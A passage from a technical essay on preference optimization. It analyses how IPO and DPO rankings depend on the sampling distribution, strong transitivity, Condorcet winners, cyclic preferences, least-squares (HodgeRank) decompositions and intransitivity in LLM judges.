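| Response 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
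| Response 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Each column gives the win rates when nearly all samples are the response named at its top. Response 1 comes first, with a win rate of 0.55, when nearly all samples are response 2. It falls to second, behind response 2, when they are response 3, and to third when they are response 4. Response 1 narrowly beats every other response, but responses 2 and 3 beat higher-numbered responses by wide margins, so sampling mostly weak responses favours them. Under a uniform μ, response 2 leads response 1 by 0.713 to 0.538.

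Strong transitivity rules this out. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ordered so that, whenever i is above j and j is above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Preferences then don't get weaker as responses get further apart in the order. The matrix above isn't strongly transitive because response 4 loses 95% of the time to response 2 but only 55% of the time to response 1.

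With strongly transitive preferences, IPO never reverses the order, whatever μ is. This is Theorem 8 in Chen and colleagues, and it follows from checking every opponent. Take two responses, i above k:

- Against an opponent below both, i does at least as well as k, directly from the definition.
- An opponent above both beats k at least as often as it beats i, so i again does at least as well.
- Against an opponent between them, i wins at least half the time and k at most half.
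- Against i or k itself, the bracket is P(i,k) − 1/2, which is not negative.

The converse also holds. If the majority order is transitive but strong transitivity fails for some i above j above k, then either j beats k more often than i does, and IPO ranks j above i when μ is concentrated on k, or i beats j more often than it beats k, and IPO ranks k above j when μ is concentrated on i. IPO therefore follows the majority order under every sampling distribution exactly when strong transitivity holds.

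The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, as does the Thurstone model, which uses normally distributed errors, but real preferences may not. Of the 7,497 sets that Chen and colleagues built from HelpSteer ratings, 4,924 were strongly transitive, so μ could change the order in at most 34% of them. The simulation did not use direct comparisons, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

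### What DPO does with the same samples

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO recovers the true rewards whatever μ is, so its optimal policy does not depend on μ. This raises the question of whether IPO's optimal policy depends on μ because IPO drops that model.

IPO keeps the same order as DPO here, but the differences between its scores depend on the opponents. Take two responses with rewards of 2 and 1:

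| Reward of the opponent | Win rate, reward 2 | Win rate, reward 1 | Difference | Change in odds under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.245 | × 11.6 |
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 | × 4.5 |
| −5 | 0.9991 | 0.9975 | 0.0016 | × 1.02 |

Both responses almost always beat a very weak opponent and almost always lose to a very strong one, so IPO barely distinguishes them in either case. Their win rates differ most when the opponent's reward is halfway between theirs. DPO multiplies the odds by exp(1/τ) in every row, because the two responses' rewards differ by 1 whatever the opponent.

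A drawback of using a bounded score is that a model trained on comparisons with much older and weaker models can end up only slightly favoring an excellent answer over a good one. Lowering τ enlarges the small differences among the best answers, but it also enlarges every other difference, including the larger ones between poor and mediocre answers.

Under Bradley–Terry, changing μ can't reverse the ranking of two responses, but it can reverse the ranking of two policies. In an example that Munos and colleagues devised for another purpose, responses y1, y2 and y3 have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Policy A gives y1 two thirds of the time and y2 one third, while policy B always gives y3. A has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69. If μ always produces y1, B wins 66.7% of comparisons and A wins 63.3%. If μ always produces y2, B wins 18.2% and A wins 23.3%. This reversal matters when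 training can't adjust each response's probability separately. If it could, the best policy without a penalty would always give y2, whether judged by average reward or by win rate.

DPO loses its advantage when the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because its optimum is then no longer the same for every μ, as Chen and colleagues show in their Proposition 28. Suppose μ produces almost nothing except i and j. The fitted rewards must then reproduce P(i,j). If the same rewards do this for every pair, they reproduce the whole preference matrix, so the preferences fit Bradley–Terry by definition.

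Munos and colleagues had already proved the equivalent result for reward models. Suppose the fitted rewards predict the wrong probability that y is preferred to y', and the sampling distribution changes so that every response except y' is half as likely and y' gets the remaining probability. Under the original distribution, the rewards matched y's overall win rate because the errors on different opponents cancelled out. Under the new one, the error on y' has more weight, so the errors no longer cancel and the rewards have to change. The result also holds for DPO, because DPO and RLHF with the fitted reward have the same optimal policy provided that a best-fitting reward exists. Azar and colleagues show this in an appendix, even for preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

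The earlier argument that DPO and IPO rank the four responses in the same order holds for any preference matrix and any shared μ, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ and DPO's fitted rewards are finite. Every reversal described above for IPO therefore also occurs in DPO. On the four-response matrix with a uniform μ, DPO's fitted reward is about 0.85 higher for y4 than for y1. When 70% of the samples are y2 and the rest are split equally among the other three responses, it is about 0.42 higher for y1 than for y4.

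This narrows down the possible explanations for the odd result on that matrix, where DPO picked y1 and IPO picked y4. Azar and colleagues do not state which μ they used or how many times they sampled each pair. But a μ that puts most of its probability on y2 would make both methods pick y1, so no choice of μ explains the disagreement.

The pair counts may still have been uneven in a way that no single μ would produce, the sample may have been too small for DPO to have a finite optimum, or training may have ended early. Early stopping looks less likely if pairs were equally common, because the exact gradient at a uniform policy already favours y4 and pushes y1 slightly down. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is poor evidence that DPO and IPO favour different responses when given the same unlimited data.

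### Choosing the samples

One defense of using a fixed opponent is that the developer controls μ. For any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner c, some μ makes IPO rank c first. The proof, in the first part of Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5, uses a μ that samples c almost every time. Against c, c itself ties and every other response loses more often than not. This μ also gives every other response a positive probability, small enough that c still ranks first.

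If c beats every rival with a probability of at least p, any share of the samples above 1/(2p) is enough to guarantee that c ranks first. A share m on c contributes at least m(p − 1/2) to its lead over a rival, and the remaining samples can reduce that lead by at most (1 − m)/2, because c wins at least half the time against each of them. The threshold is two thirds when p is 75% and about 98% when p is 51%.

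At 98%, both draws produce c about 96% of the time, and comparing a response with itself provides no training signal. The recipe is also somewhat circular, since a developer who knew which response was the Condorcet winner could train the model to give it directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that P is unknown and suggest estimating it from comparisons, perhaps with dueling bandits, which are algorithms that use past results to choose which pair to compare next. They leave the method for later work.

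The guarantee describes the worst case, and much smaller changes to the sampling distribution are often enough. In the earlier example with probabilities of 58.3% and 91.7%, response 1 ranks first when the weakest response makes up less than 20% of the samples. Chen and colleagues argue that such distributions are realistic, because people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. This is a fair argument for sampling from a strong model, although how strong it needs to be depends on P.

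If there is no Condorcet winner, the closest substitute is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside the set more than half the time. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it contains all three colours. A fourth colour that lost to each of these would be outside the set.

By the second part of Theorem 5, some μ ranks every member of the Smith set above every response outside it. The proof uses a distribution over the members against which each member wins at least half the time. This distribution is the equilibrium of the game with all preferences among the members reversed, and it exists for the same reason that a preference equilibrium does. No member beats it more than half the time under the reversed preferences, so every member wins at least half the time against it under the real ones. Each outsider loses to every member more often than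 not, so its win rate against this distribution is below one half. Adding a small share of the other responses again leaves every member ranked above every outsider.

The published proof reverses both inequalities, putting members of the Smith set at or below one half and non-members above it. Correcting the inequalities repairs the proof, and the theorem is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that the theorem is stronger than the known guarantee for the unregularised preference equilibrium, which gives probability only to members of the Smith set but may give some of them none.

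Choosing μ can't always recover the whole order, though. The second part of Proposition 6 says that some transitive preferences defeat every μ that gives each response some probability. A matrix different from the one in the paper makes the reason easy to see. Let the order be 1, 2, 3, 4, with

- P(1,2) = P(1,4) = P(3,4) = 0.6
- P(1,3) = P(2,4) = 0.75
- P(2,3) = 0.9

The relevant differences are

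s(1) − s(2) = 0.1(μ(1) + μ(2)) − 0.15(μ(3) + μ(4))

s(3) − s(4) = 0.1(μ(3) + μ(4)) − 0.15(μ(1) + μ(2))

Response 1 stays at or above response 2 only if the top two make up at least 60% of the samples, and response 3 stays at or above response 4 only if the bottom two make up at least 60%, so no sampling distribution can preserve both orderings. If only the best answer matters, the developer can sample the top two more often and accept that responses 3 and 4 swap places. At small τ, this swap affects very little of the probability.

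### Better samples and a more concentrated policy

Sampling more good responses also affects how strongly IPO favours them. Chen and colleagues study this for strongly transitive preferences, where μ can change the sizes of the differences between responses but not their order. Their Theorem 10 compares two sampling distributions, one of which shifts probability towards higher-ranked responses. For a response i ranked above k, the shift increases i's lead if, for every m, the average of P(i,j) − P(k,j) over the m strongest opponents j is at least the average over all opponents.

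The condition holds, roughly, when strong opponents separate i from k better than weak ones do. Responses near the top usually satisfy it, for the reason shown in the table of Bradley–Terry opponents. Suppose four responses have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −5. Under a uniform μ, the first response's win rate is 0.153 higher than the second's. If μ instead gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the gap is 0.192. At τ = 0.1, the first response's odds against the second rise by a factor of 4.6 with the uniform μ and 6.8 with the unequal shares.

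The third and fourth responses do not satisfy the condition, and the same shift reduces the difference between them from 0.343 to 0.275. Better samples therefore increase the differences among good answers but can reduce those among bad answers.

The theorem's conclusion that the lead strictly increases is slightly too strong. With only two responses, the condition holds, but the lead is P(1,2) − 1/2 for every μ. In general, the condition ensures only that the lead does not shrink. The lead grows if μ moves between groups of opponents for which the averages differ.

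To argue that the condition is common, Chen and colleagues consider Bradley–Terry preferences with a few good responses and a long tail of poor ones. Suppose that H of the K responses have rewards of at least 0 and the rest have rewards of at most −δ, where δ is above about 2.08. The condition then holds for every pair of good responses whose rewards differ by at least

8 ( H/K + exp(−δ) )

With 10 good responses out of 10,000 and δ = 7, a difference of 0.015 is enough. That proportion is plausible for a language model, since most of its possible outputs are nonsense, but it counts every possible response equally, regardless of how often a real model would produce it.

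They find a weaker effect of the same kind for DPO. Shifting a little probability towards rarely sampled responses, or towards the response with the lowest fitted reward, reduces a weighted average of the differences between fitted rewards. This result can apply only when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because under that model DPO's optimum does not depend on μ.

Chen and colleagues warn that the extra concentration makes the model's answers less varied. In a single round of training, a developer can offset much of it by raising τ. In the example with four rewards, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.125 restores the odds between the top two responses to their value under uniform sampling, but leaves the third and fourth responses closer together than they were under uniform sampling. This happens because τ rescales every difference by the same factor, while a change in μ affects each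 pair differently.

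## What the win rate means when preferences are intransitive

IPO's score, the win rate s(i), is well defined even when preferences are cyclic. It is an average of probabilities, so it exists and lies between 0 and 1 for every preference matrix and every μ. However, the ranking it produces can depend on μ. One response ranks at least as high as another for every μ only if it does at least as well against every opponent. The ranking can't agree with every pairwise majority if the majorities form a cycle, and it may not even if they don't.

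No single set of scores, whether IPO's win rates or Bradley–Terry rewards, can represent a loop in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The win rate still accurately measures how often a response beats a draw from μ.

### Scores in a three-way cycle

Suppose that each majority in this loop is 1/2 + a. Response 1 ties with itself, beats 2 with probability 1/2 + a and beats 3 with probability 1/2 − a. Averaging over μ, and doing the same for the other two responses, gives

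s(1) = 1/2 + a( μ(2) − μ(3) )

s(2) = 1/2 + a( μ(3) − μ(1) )

s(3) = 1/2 + a( μ(1) − μ(2) )

With a = 0.3 and sampling shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the win rates are 0.53, 0.41 and 0.56. Response 3 comes first because it beats response 1, which makes up half the samples. Response 2 comes last, although people prefer it to response 3 80% of the time. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 38%, 11% and 51%.

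Subtracting the scores shows which majorities survive:

s(1) − s(2) = a( 1 − 3μ(3) )

The other two differences have the same form. The scores therefore agree with the majority preference between two responses exactly when the remaining response makes up less than a third of the samples. The three shares can't all be below a third, so the scores always fail to match at least one majority preference. In the example, they fail to match the preference for 2 over 3, because response 1 has half the samples. Small changes in the data can also change the winner. If 5% of the samples move from response 1 to response 2, response 1 takes the lead by 0.545 to 0.530.

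With a uniform μ, all three win rates are one half, as they were for Ana, Bob and Carla, and IPO returns the reference policy as it would if nobody had any preference. This is reasonable when the reference is uniform, since nothing favours any of the three responses, but less obviously so when the reference gives 80% probability to response 1 and 10% to each of the others. IPO with a uniform μ keeps those probabilities at every τ, whereas the regularised equilibrium calculated earlier for this cycle moves much of response 1's probability to response 3, which beats it.

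The same thing happens with a finite dataset. Azar and colleagues name a dataset of three comparisons in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, but they run their experiment on the ordered dataset instead. The cyclic result is easy to work out. Write c₀ = 1/(2τ) for the target in the IPO loss. The total loss over the three records is

( h(a,b) − c₀ )² + ( h(b,c) − c₀ )² + ( h(c,a) − c₀ )²

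Since each h is a difference between two values of v, the three h's add up to zero. The cross-terms in the expansion cancel, leaving the sum of the squared h's plus 3c₀². This is smallest when h = 0 for every pair, so the best policy is the reference, whatever τ is.

DPO would return the reference here too. Its loss is a convex function of the same three quantities, which must sum to zero, so the loss is lowest when all three are equal, and therefore zero. The cyclic dataset therefore wouldn't show what Azar and colleagues wanted to demonstrate, that DPO, unlike IPO, ignores the reference when one response wins all its comparisons.

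### The score as a least-squares fit

With more responses, we need a way to measure how much of the preference matrix the scores preserve. Start from the margin P(i,j) − 1/2, which is positive when i beats j. If the margins came from a single set of scores f, each one would equal f(i) − f(j). In general no f achieves this, but we can look for the closest fit by minimising

E[ ( P(i,j) − 1/2 − (f(i) − f(j)) )² ], where i and j both come from μ

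Setting the derivative for f(i) to zero gives

f(i) − f̄ = Σ_j μ(j) ( P(i,j) − 1/2 ) = s(i) − 1/2

where f̄ is the average of f under μ. The best-fitting scores are therefore the win rates, up to a constant. The population IPO loss is this same fit with f(i) replaced by τ v(i), apart from a scale factor and a constant. IPO finds the single set of scores that comes closest to the preference margins, then uses τ to turn those scores into changes in log-probability.

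The idea is older than language-model training. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, ranked items by fitting score differences to pairwise comparisons in this way, a method now often called HodgeRank. They showed that the fit gives the Borda count when every pair has been compared and all pairs have equal weight. Combinatorial Hodge theory is a discrete version of a theory from geometry that splits a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. In ranking, the downhill part comes from the scores and the circulating part is the remainder:

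R(i,j) = P(i,j) − 1/2 − ( s(i) − s(j) )

For every response i, the average of R(i,j) over opponents from μ is zero, so if a response does better than the scores predict against some opponents, it does worse than they predict against others. The score differences and the remainder R are also orthogonal, so the average squared margin equals the average squared score difference plus the average squared remainder. We can therefore calculate what share of the average squared margin the scores account for.

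In the three-way cycle, the scores under a uniform μ capture none of them. In the four-response matrix that Azar and colleagues used, where y4 beats three responses that form a cycle, the scores capture about 39%. Each row of the table lists the majority winner first.

| Pair | Margin | Difference in win rates | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| y2 over y3 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
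| y3 over y1 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| y4 over y1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| y4 over y2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| y4 over y3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The squared margins add up to 0.553 and the squared score differences to 0.216. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves the sum of a loop of strength 0.31 through y1, y2 and y3 and a loop of strength 0.06 through y1, y2 and y4, so almost all of the remainder circulates among y1, y2 and y3.

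The scores reverse two majorities of 75%, the preference for y2 over y3 and the preference for y3 over y1. With a uniform μ, the scores preserve a majority in a three-way cycle only if its margin is above the cycle's average margin. The fourth response doesn't affect this, because it beats the other three equally often. The average margin here is 0.33, and only the 99% majority has a larger one.

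Breaking the loop requires reversing only one majority. The order y4, y1, y2, y3, for example, contradicts only the preference for y3 over y1. Kemeny's voting rule selects the ranking that disagrees least with the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues contrast it with their own least-squares fit, which is easy to compute, whereas finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard and becomes infeasible in practice for large sets.

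### Cycles and the choice of samples

The remainder is also the reason that score differences depend on μ. Suppose that we calculate s and R using μ, and then replace the opponents with draws from another distribution μ'. Substituting the definition of R gives the new difference:

s'(i) − s'(k) = s(i) − s(k) + Σ_j μ'(j) ( R(i,j) − R(k,j) )

If R is zero everywhere, the last term disappears and changing μ has no effect. In the four-response matrix, moving from a uniform μ to one with 70% of the samples on y2 and the rest split equally makes the last term −0.258 for y4 against y1. This outweighs y4's lead of 0.19 and explains the reversal described earlier.

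The scores can capture a large share of the squared margins even when preferences are far from free of cycles. With 70% of the samples on y2, that share is about 67% instead of 39%, although the preferences haven't changed. Most comparisons between different responses now involve y2, and comparisons that all share one response can't form a cycle. As μ concentrates on a single response, the share approaches 100%, and the dataset fits a ranking well because it contains little evidence about whether cycles exist.

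A remainder doesn't prove that there is a cycle either. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, separate cyclicality, meaning a non-zero remainder, from intransitivity, meaning a preference relation that actually goes in a loop. In their example, the margins for the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) are

α(1, 2, 1) + β(1, −1, 1)

where α is the strength of an ordinary ranking and β is the strength of a cycle. The majorities form a loop only if α is below β/2. If α is above 2β, the preferences are strongly transitive despite the cyclic part.

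If α = 0.1 and β = 0.15, response 1 beats response 2 75% of the time, response 2 beats response 3 75% of the time, and response 1 beats response 3 55% of the time. These preferences contain no loop, and under a uniform μ the win rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 rank the responses correctly. But the differences between these win rates account for only 47% of the sum of squared margins.

Even when all judges agree, differences in win rate can't fully match the preference margins, because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the judges share one strict ranking of K equally sampled responses, every margin is 0.5, but win rates differ more between responses that are further apart in the ranking. The differences in win rate then capture 2(K + 1)/(3K) of the sum of squared margins, which is 83% for four responses and close to two thirds for a large number.

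One way to check for this effect is to fit score differences to the log-odds of winning instead, because that fit is exact when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Jiang and colleagues list log-odds among the quantities their method can use. On the four-response matrix with a uniform μ, the share captured falls only from 39% to 36%, so the poor fit there comes from the loop.

Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting the remainder next to any ranking, to show how far the ranking can be trusted. In their example, people comparing foods may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. A win rate could likewise separate a language model's good answers from its bad ones, even if the order among the good ones means little.

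When some pairs have no comparisons, the remainder splits further into two parts. One is inconsistency among three items, and the other appears only around longer loops. Independent draws from μ eventually produce every pair, so the second part vanishes with unlimited data. But many public preference datasets contain only two responses for each prompt, which is too few to form any loop.

### What majority labels change

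Some deployments replace the annotators' labels for a pair with their majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. IPO's score changes similarly, because each entry of P for two different responses becomes 0 or 1 unless the vote is tied.

If every preference between distinct responses is 0 or 1, a Condorcet winner c has a win rate of 1 − μ(c)/2. Any other response j loses to c, so its win rate is at most 1 − μ(c) − μ(j)/2. The Condorcet winner therefore ranks first for every μ that includes all the responses. If the majorities form a consistent order, the win rate ranks all the responses in that order, because preferences of 0 and 1 that follow an order are strongly transitive. With such preferences, the ranking can therefore contradict a majority only if the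 majorities contain a cycle.

The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. The result also assumes enough labels to identify each majority. If 60% of people prefer i to j, a majority vote of three annotators favours i about 65% of the time, so training on such votes moves P only slightly towards 0 or 1. Majority votes also don't resolve cycles. On the four-response matrix with a uniform μ, they would leave y1, y2 and y3 tied at a win rate of 0.375, with y4 at 0.875.

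### Telling a cycle from noise

Labels can form a loop even when the underlying preferences don't. If judges flip a coin for each of three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are loops, so the chance of a loop is 25%. Suppose instead that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 each at 60%, which puts 1 over 3 at 69%. With one label per pair, the chance of a loop is still 22%. It falls to about 7.5% if the two 60% preferences rise to 80%.

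In the 60% example, collecting 25 labels for each pair and taking the majority reduces the chance of a loop to about 4%. A single cyclic set of three labels, like the one Azar and colleagues give, is therefore very weak evidence of cyclic preferences, and it is sensible for IPO to return the reference policy in that case.

If each member of a group is consistent, the cycles the group can produce are also limited. Anyone with a strict ranking of three responses holds at most two of the three preferences in a loop, so the group's three probabilities add up to at most 2. Ana, Bob and Carla reach this limit, with three majorities of two thirds.

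The probabilities in the cycle with three majorities of 80% add up to 2.4, and those in the loop from the four-response matrix add up to 2.49. Both exceed the limit of 2, so pooling people from one population who have different but consistent preferences can't produce either cycle. They would require individuals whose own preferences are cyclic, different judges for different pairs, or judges who apply different standards to different pairs. Longer loops allow larger majorities, since all the majorities in a loop of n responses can reach (n − 1)/n.

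### How often people's preferences are cyclic

Singh and Davidov cite experiments published between 1969 and 2021 that report intransitive choices, along with papers from 1985 and 1992 that dispute how common such choices are. These studies are about choice in general, so they don't show how often people would form cycles when comparing long answers from a chatbot.

We can't tell from the simulated matrices that Chen and colleagues built from HelpSteer ratings either, because the researchers switched criteria between pairs. A direct measurement would need at least three responses to each prompt, with the same people judging every pair several times.

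The best recent evidence on pooled human judgements comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The paper fits a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings to votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when it couldn't save everyone.

The fit contained three rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors, executives and people who were crossing legally. The third, with 15%, followed neither pattern.

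This shows disagreement, which does not necessarily produce a cycle. If each choice followed one of these rankings without error, the ranking with 59% would decide every majority, so the majorities would be transitive. Errors make that outcome less certain.

### How often language-model judges are intransitive

Developers often use language models as judges, so a judge's inconsistencies can become part of P. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of other models' outputs. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in all four scenarios, generally more so when the models it compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo's, and their non-transitivity stayed fairly constant across the scenarios.

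Both judges are now old models. Noise alone would also produce more loops between close competitors, as calculated above, so the GPT-4-Turbo pattern doesn't by itself establish a stable cycle. Rewording the question doesn't seem to help much, since earlier attempts with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement, according to *ELSPR* (2025).

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts three-way cycles separately for each document a judge evaluates, which can show where they are concentrated. It also notes that cycles are ubiquitous when the alternatives are nearly equal. The count therefore needs to be compared with the number that noise would produce.

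Chawla and colleagues made such a comparison with seven open-weight models on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks asked questions with correct answers, namely which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of presentation. The options were labeled with random letters.

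The test measures departures from strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average win rate and took every triple i, j, k in that order. The shortfall is the amount, if any, by which P(i,k) is below the larger of P(i,j) and P(j,k). To correct for the shortfall that sampling noise produces, they fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each preference from the difference in average win rates. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve, each with the same number of comparisons as the real data, and subtracted the average simulated shortfall from the observed one.

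They repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of instructions and presentation order to rule out effects of wording and order. The excess was statistically significant at the 5% level in every case. The table gives the median excess for some of the models and tasks, and the effective number of rankings in the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to the same choices.

| Model | Task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
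|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Moral dilemmas | 0.092 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Moral dilemmas | 0.078 | 4.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | City populations | 0.017 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | City populations | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

An excess of 0.092 means the average shortfall across triples was about nine percentage points larger than noise would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the effect is detectable but far too small to matter.

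Preferences can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, so these figures aren't rates of cyclic preferences. Some cycles did occur. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

As shown earlier, IPO's ranking can depend on μ when strong transitivity fails. The results therefore suggest that, when these models act as judges, the choice of sampled responses can change how IPO ranks some responses.

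Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the violations, but their test supports a slightly weaker claim. Their curve uses differences in average win rates to approximate differences in underlying scores, and their justification for this assumes that the scores are close together. On easy factual questions, the scores may be far apart. Still, the larger excesses look too big to come from this approximation alone, especially on tasks without a correct answer.

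The factual tasks show that an intransitive judge may simply be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% for the dataset as a whole. If a preference dataset contains this kind of error, the cyclic part of P reflects the judge's errors about particular items, and a method that preserves that part would preserve the errors too.

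### Preference models with a cyclic part

The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted can represent cycles even though each of its rankings is transitive, just as three people with consistent preferences can together produce a cycle. The model generates each comparison by drawing one of up to five rankings and applying a Bradley–Terry model for that ranking, with some chance of a random answer. To test the mixture, they split the pairs into five equal groups and predicted all the comparisons in each group from those in the other four.

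In most cases, the mixture predicted the withheld comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

A mixture of several rankings doesn't explain all the violations, though. OLMo 3 7B had one of the larger excesses on half-lives, but the mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking there. Gemma 4 31B shows the same mismatch on the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that nothing outside the choices themselves has yet confirmed that the rankings exist. The mixture also can't produce a three-way loop whose probabilities add to more than 2, because the limit for consistent people applies to Bradley–Terry choices as well.

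A more direct approach adds a cyclic term to the reward. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, model the log-odds that i beats j as

r(i) − r(j) + c(i,j), where c(i,j) = −c(j,i)

The first part is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. For the cyclic term, the model represents each response as a unit vector in a space with an even number of dimensions. In two dimensions, c(i,j) is proportional to the sine of the angle from i's vector to j's. Three responses whose vectors are 120 degrees apart then form a cycle. If the scale factor is 1, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%, and a larger factor raises that probability.

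An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses only the arrows. Huang and colleagues prove that this makes it hard to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, as one does in the four-response matrix. It is impossible in two dimensions, because an arrow beats only arrows that lie within a half-turn on one side of it, and the arrows of a cycle never all fit within one half-turn. Four or more dimensions allow some such patterns, but for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which no arrow can beat every member. Adding a scalar reward solves the problem, because the dominant response can have a high r.

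Huang and colleagues report a small benefit on held-out comparisons. Their model built on Gemma-2B-it shows a 1.23% gain on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and they highlight better performance on the part that deals with ties. This is modest evidence that the added term is useful, and weaker evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, since a more flexible model can predict better for other reasons.

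Huang and colleagues also trained chatbots with the new preference model. The best one had a win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, and beat models trained with Bradley–Terry or the General Preference Model. But they also changed the training algorithm, which starts mostly with the transitive part of the preferences and gradually brings in the cyclic part. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of modelling cycles.

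The hybrid model's split between reward and cycle also depends on a choice of opponents. The theorem behind the split makes it unique by requiring the cyclic term to average to zero over a uniform distribution of arrows. IPO averages over μ instead, and it uses probabilities rather than log-odds. The reward r therefore differs from the win rate against μ and can rank responses differently.

A preference model with a cyclic part doesn't change IPO's optimal policy for a given P and μ, since IPO uses only the win rates. But a developer who trains with IPO can use the model's estimate of the whole preference matrix to calculate win rates against other sampling distributions without collecting new labels. The developer can then see which rankings would change before deciding which responses to sample. The accuracy of these win rates depends on how well the model predicts preferences between pairs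 that nobody has compared.

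## Whether training on finite data reaches the win-rate optimum

The formula for IPO's optimal policy assumes unlimited data, pairs of independent draws from μ, and a policy that can give any response any probability. Real datasets have few pairs for each prompt, and the pairs are often not independent draws from μ. A neural network also can't change the probability of one response without changing others. Each of these differences can move the trained policy away from the win-rate optimum.

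### Responses missing from the data

In the earlier example with three responses and a uniform π_ref, μ never produces y3. Azar and colleagues show that the loss is then zero for every policy with

π(y1)/π(y2) = exp( (s(y1) − s(y2))/τ )

whatever probability y3 has. If every judge prefers y1 to y2 and τ = 1, the ratio is about 1.65. A policy that gives the three responses 31%, 19% and 50% has zero loss, and so does one that gives y3 99% and splits the rest in the same ratio.

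The objective behind the loss still has a single optimum, because y3 has a win rate against y1 and y2 even if nobody measures it. The labels contain no information about that win rate, so the trained policy depends on how training runs. If each response has its own logit and training starts from π_ref, gradient descent never changes y3's logit. In this example, the resulting policy is the one that would be optimal if y3 won half its comparisons against μ. At τ = 0.1, y3 ends up with a probability of about 7.5%, whatever its actual win rate.

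Multiplying the probabilities of the winner and the loser by the same factor leaves IPO's loss unchanged. The loss therefore controls the ratio of the two probabilities but doesn't keep either one near its reference value. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that this makes the KL penalty ineffective.

Policies with the same loss can differ greatly in their KL divergence from the reference. Suppose that the two compared responses each have a reference probability of 10% and other responses share the remaining 80%. With unanimous judges and τ = 1, one policy with zero loss leaves the pair's total at 20% and has a divergence of 0.006. Another policy with zero loss raises the total to 99% and has a divergence of about 1.6. The objective would penalise the second policy heavily for this divergence, but the loss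 does not distinguish between the two.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so if the model being trained generated the responses, μ and π_ref formally have the same support, as the uniqueness proof for unlimited data assumes. But a finite dataset has only a few responses for each prompt, so the criticism still applies.

As a remedy, Jiang, Huang and Wei propose adding a term that rewards the model for giving high probability to the examples used to train the reference. This term controls the probabilities themselves, but it differs from IPO's penalty, so the optimum no longer follows the win-rate formula.

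### Pairs that nobody compares

Even when every response appears in the data, some pairs may not. A comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that the dataset compares. Let w(i,j) be the share of comparisons that are between i and j, and write v(i) = log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) as before. Setting the derivative of the IPO loss to zero gives one equation for each response i:

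Σ_j w(i,j) [ v(i) − v(j) − (P(i,j) − 1/2)/τ ] = 0

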